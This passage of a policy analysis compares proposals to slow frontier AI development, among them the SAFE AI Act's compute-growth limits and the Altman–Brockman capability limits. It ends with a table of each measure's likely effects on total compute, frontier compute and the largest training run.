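In November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They describe it as a minimum standard that states could exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

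A later discussion draft would let CAISI, an agency in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also limit "inputs to the development of frontier models" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could impose several of the controls described above.

If CAISI limited one company after a safety failure, rivals might take its chips. If it gave every frontier developer the same limit, frontier compute would fall and other users would get more chips. If it limited only research compute, developers could use those chips to serve customers instead. None of these limits would directly reduce the number of chips TSMC makes.

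Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If a leading developer's compute grew threefold to fourfold a year, it would be five to eight times as large by then. A limit on growth would start from that higher level unless CAISI ordered a reduction. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but stopping one model does not take away the chips that run it.

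### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin reports that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

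The proposal limits what models can do but not how many chips developers have. A developer that reached the limit could use its chips to serve more customers and spend the revenue on more chips. Total AI compute and frontier compute might therefore keep growing as fast as before.

One advantage of a capability limit over a fixed compute limit is that better algorithms do not loosen it. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations is still not allowed to train a more capable one. But the limit works only if it measures the capabilities that matter. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but a developer might stay within a perplexity limit and still improve its model through reinforcement learning.

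The policy writer Anton Leicht warns that politicians may adopt a flawed way to slow AI if nobody works out a better one in time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he writes that supporters of "pacing" have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. Some of their proposals would limit chips, while others would limit research or the models themselves. These proposals could have quite different effects on compute, as the table shows for a market with scarce chips.

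| Measure | Total AI compute | Frontier compute | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules or a chip registry | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change |
| Cap on one developer | Little change | Falls only by what rivals do not take | Can grow, but shrinks if the cap hits the leader |
| Cap on every frontier developer | Little change at first, then falls as orders weaken | Falls, unless new developers take the chips | Shrinks |
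| Limit on the size of a training run | No direct change | No direct change | Shrinks, but better algorithms loosen the limit |
| Cap on the research share of compute | No direct change, may rise with revenue | No direct change, may rise with revenue | Probably shrinks at first |
| Limit on chip production | Grows more slowly | Grows more slowly, unless developers outbid other users | May not shrink |
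| Tax on all AI chips | Falls slightly, and more once supply can respond | Falls slightly, if at all | Little change |
| Public compute for researchers | Rises slightly | Falls slightly | Little change |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ownership limit and research ban | Falls only if governments also stop production or shut down chips | Falls sharply | Shrinks sharply |
| SAFE AI Act's growth limits | Little direct change | Falls if CAISI limits every developer's compute | Shrinks if CAISI limits training compute |
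| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | No direct change, may rise with revenue | No direct change, may rise with revenue | Shrinks only if a larger run would break the limit |
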